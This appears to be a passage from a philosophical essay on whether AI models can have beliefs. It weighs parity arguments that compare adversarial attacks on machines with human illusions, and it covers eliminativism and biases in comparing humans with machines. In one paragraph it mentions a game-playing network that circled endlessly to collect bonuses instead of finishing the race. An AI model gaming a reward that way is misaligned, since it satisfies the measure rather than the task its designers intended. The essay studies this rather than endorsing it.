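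The fact that humans can be fooled too can't answer doubts about machine beliefs that don't depend on machines making mistakes. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) points out that a bare language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the bare model but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because it is completely passive. He also regrets that his earlier paper seemed to rule out beliefs in the larger systems.

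### Perhaps nobody has beliefs

Someone who accepts (2) and (4) can also respond to the comparison by rejecting (5) and drawing the unwelcome conclusion that people don't have beliefs either.

A few philosophers have defended this conclusion for other reasons. Eliminativists hold that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a false theory of behavior. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that this theory explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness and has hardly improved since ancient times. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry had replaced the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. An eliminativist could say that optimized attacks show that the theory is false, and that its everyday success proves little, since astronomers who put the earth at the center of the universe also made many good predictions.

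Most philosophers reject eliminativism because everyday psychology predicts behavior so well. Two people who arrange by phone to meet in Lisbon in March can each predict where the other will be, and nobody could do that from brain scans. Critics also ask how eliminativists can believe their own theory, though eliminativists reply that the question assumes beliefs exist, which they deny. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Fodor, who wrote that if his wanting something never literally caused him to reach for it, "it's the end of the world". They also point out that explaining behavior by neurons doesn't obviously compete with explaining it by beliefs, since the same behavior can have explanations at different levels.

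The attacks on people do little to support eliminativism, because beliefs explain the resulting mistakes quite well. Even if someone proved (4), we would have to give up either (2) or (5), and we have much better reasons to accept (5) than (2).

It is easier to accept that neither people nor machines always have determinate beliefs. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a 60 percent probability but turns down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. A person could do the same, and no exact number might capture how strongly she believed the event would happen. She could still clearly believe it was more likely than not. Machine beliefs may be less determinate than ours, but indeterminacy alone doesn't separate machines from people.

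### Fair and unfair comparisons

Buckner argues that skeptics often compare machines with an idealized picture of people. He calls this bias anthropofabulation, which combines a human-centered definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. He draws on animal research, in which experimenters sometimes tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with a stranger behind Plexiglas.

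One of his examples is a network trained on a boat-racing game that steered in endless circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. Critics took this as a sign that it didn't understand the task. But players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours at a stretch building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned them a little experience, and we blame the game's designers for that rather than saying the players misunderstood the game. The comparison shows that strange behavior can be an efficient way to get a reward, though it doesn't show that the network knew it was exploiting a flaw, as the players did.

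Buckner also rejects the view that adversarial examples show a network's intelligence to be fake. He relies partly on Zhou and Firestone's experiments, where he says people predicted networks' labels with high accuracy. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the results and found much lower agreement, so this part of his case is weaker than he suggests. His other argument, that networks may be using real patterns that people can't see, doesn't depend on those experiments.

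Millière and Rathkopf describe two further biases. Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that failing a test always means lacking the ability it is meant to measure. In one study, people beat language models at handling sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had nothing comparable. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model which succeeds by a nonhuman method lacks the real ability. But a network that has found its own general way of adding can add, even if people do it differently.

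*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more recent example from tests of whether a model can keep track of what someone falsely believes. A model may be unable to answer in the required format and yet give a higher probability to the right ending of the story. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions the habit of expecting near-perfect accuracy from networks while ignoring people's slips. We could apply the same standard to people and networks, either discounting such slips or counting them.

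The same demand for fairness can also weaken the parity reply, because it would be unfair to compare volunteers who only glimpsed each picture with a model that has several minutes to reason.

### Loose analogies

Defenders of machine beliefs can make the opposite mistake and excuse too much. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives the example of Braitenberg vehicles, machines that follow very simple rules, such as turning away from light, but seem frightened, aggressive or in love to people watching them. Calling a network's error an "illusion" or a "false memory" can mislead us in the same way, because we normally use these words for creatures that have beliefs.

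*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends testing models for human biases such as anchoring, in which an initial piece of information pulls later judgments toward it. But it warns against treating the results as literal human biases, because a model's bias may come from its training data or from the way the software picks each word. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, advises researchers to list two to five other explanations for a behavior, such as role-play or confusion. It also advises against speaking of a model's intentions without evidence about the mechanism that causes the behavior.

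Comparing the surgeon riddle to the Moses illusion requires testing whether the same process causes both errors. If it does, changes to the wording should affect people and models similarly. For example, people might answer "two" when the question names Moses but notice the mistake when it names Napoleon. If a model answered "two" in both cases, the resemblance would be superficial. Without such tests, a defender of machine beliefs could count both humanlike successes and humanlike failures as evidence of belief, and nothing a model did could count against it.

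### Which versions of the objection does parity defeat?

Each version replaces "such ways" in premise (2) with a particular kind of failure. The first three are about mistakes, for which there are plenty of human examples, while the last requires behavior that no beliefs or desires explain.

| A system has no beliefs if attacks cause | Closest human case | Does parity defeat this version? |
|---|---|---|
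| Any failure | Volunteers briefly took a perturbed spider for a snake | Yes |
| Frequent failure | Participants missed most swapped photographs, but faint perturbations rarely sway people | Yes, if every kind of trick counts. No, if only faint perturbations count, but the objector then has to justify that limit |
| Failure without recovery | Participants never reported most of the swaps, but people can often correct themselves with time and new evidence | Yes, if the system has to recover without help. No, if the version covers only systems that can't recover even with help, but some models that reason may then escape it too |
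| Failure without explanation | None caused by an optimized input | Not on present evidence, though an imagined case is enough if the premise is about what belief requires |
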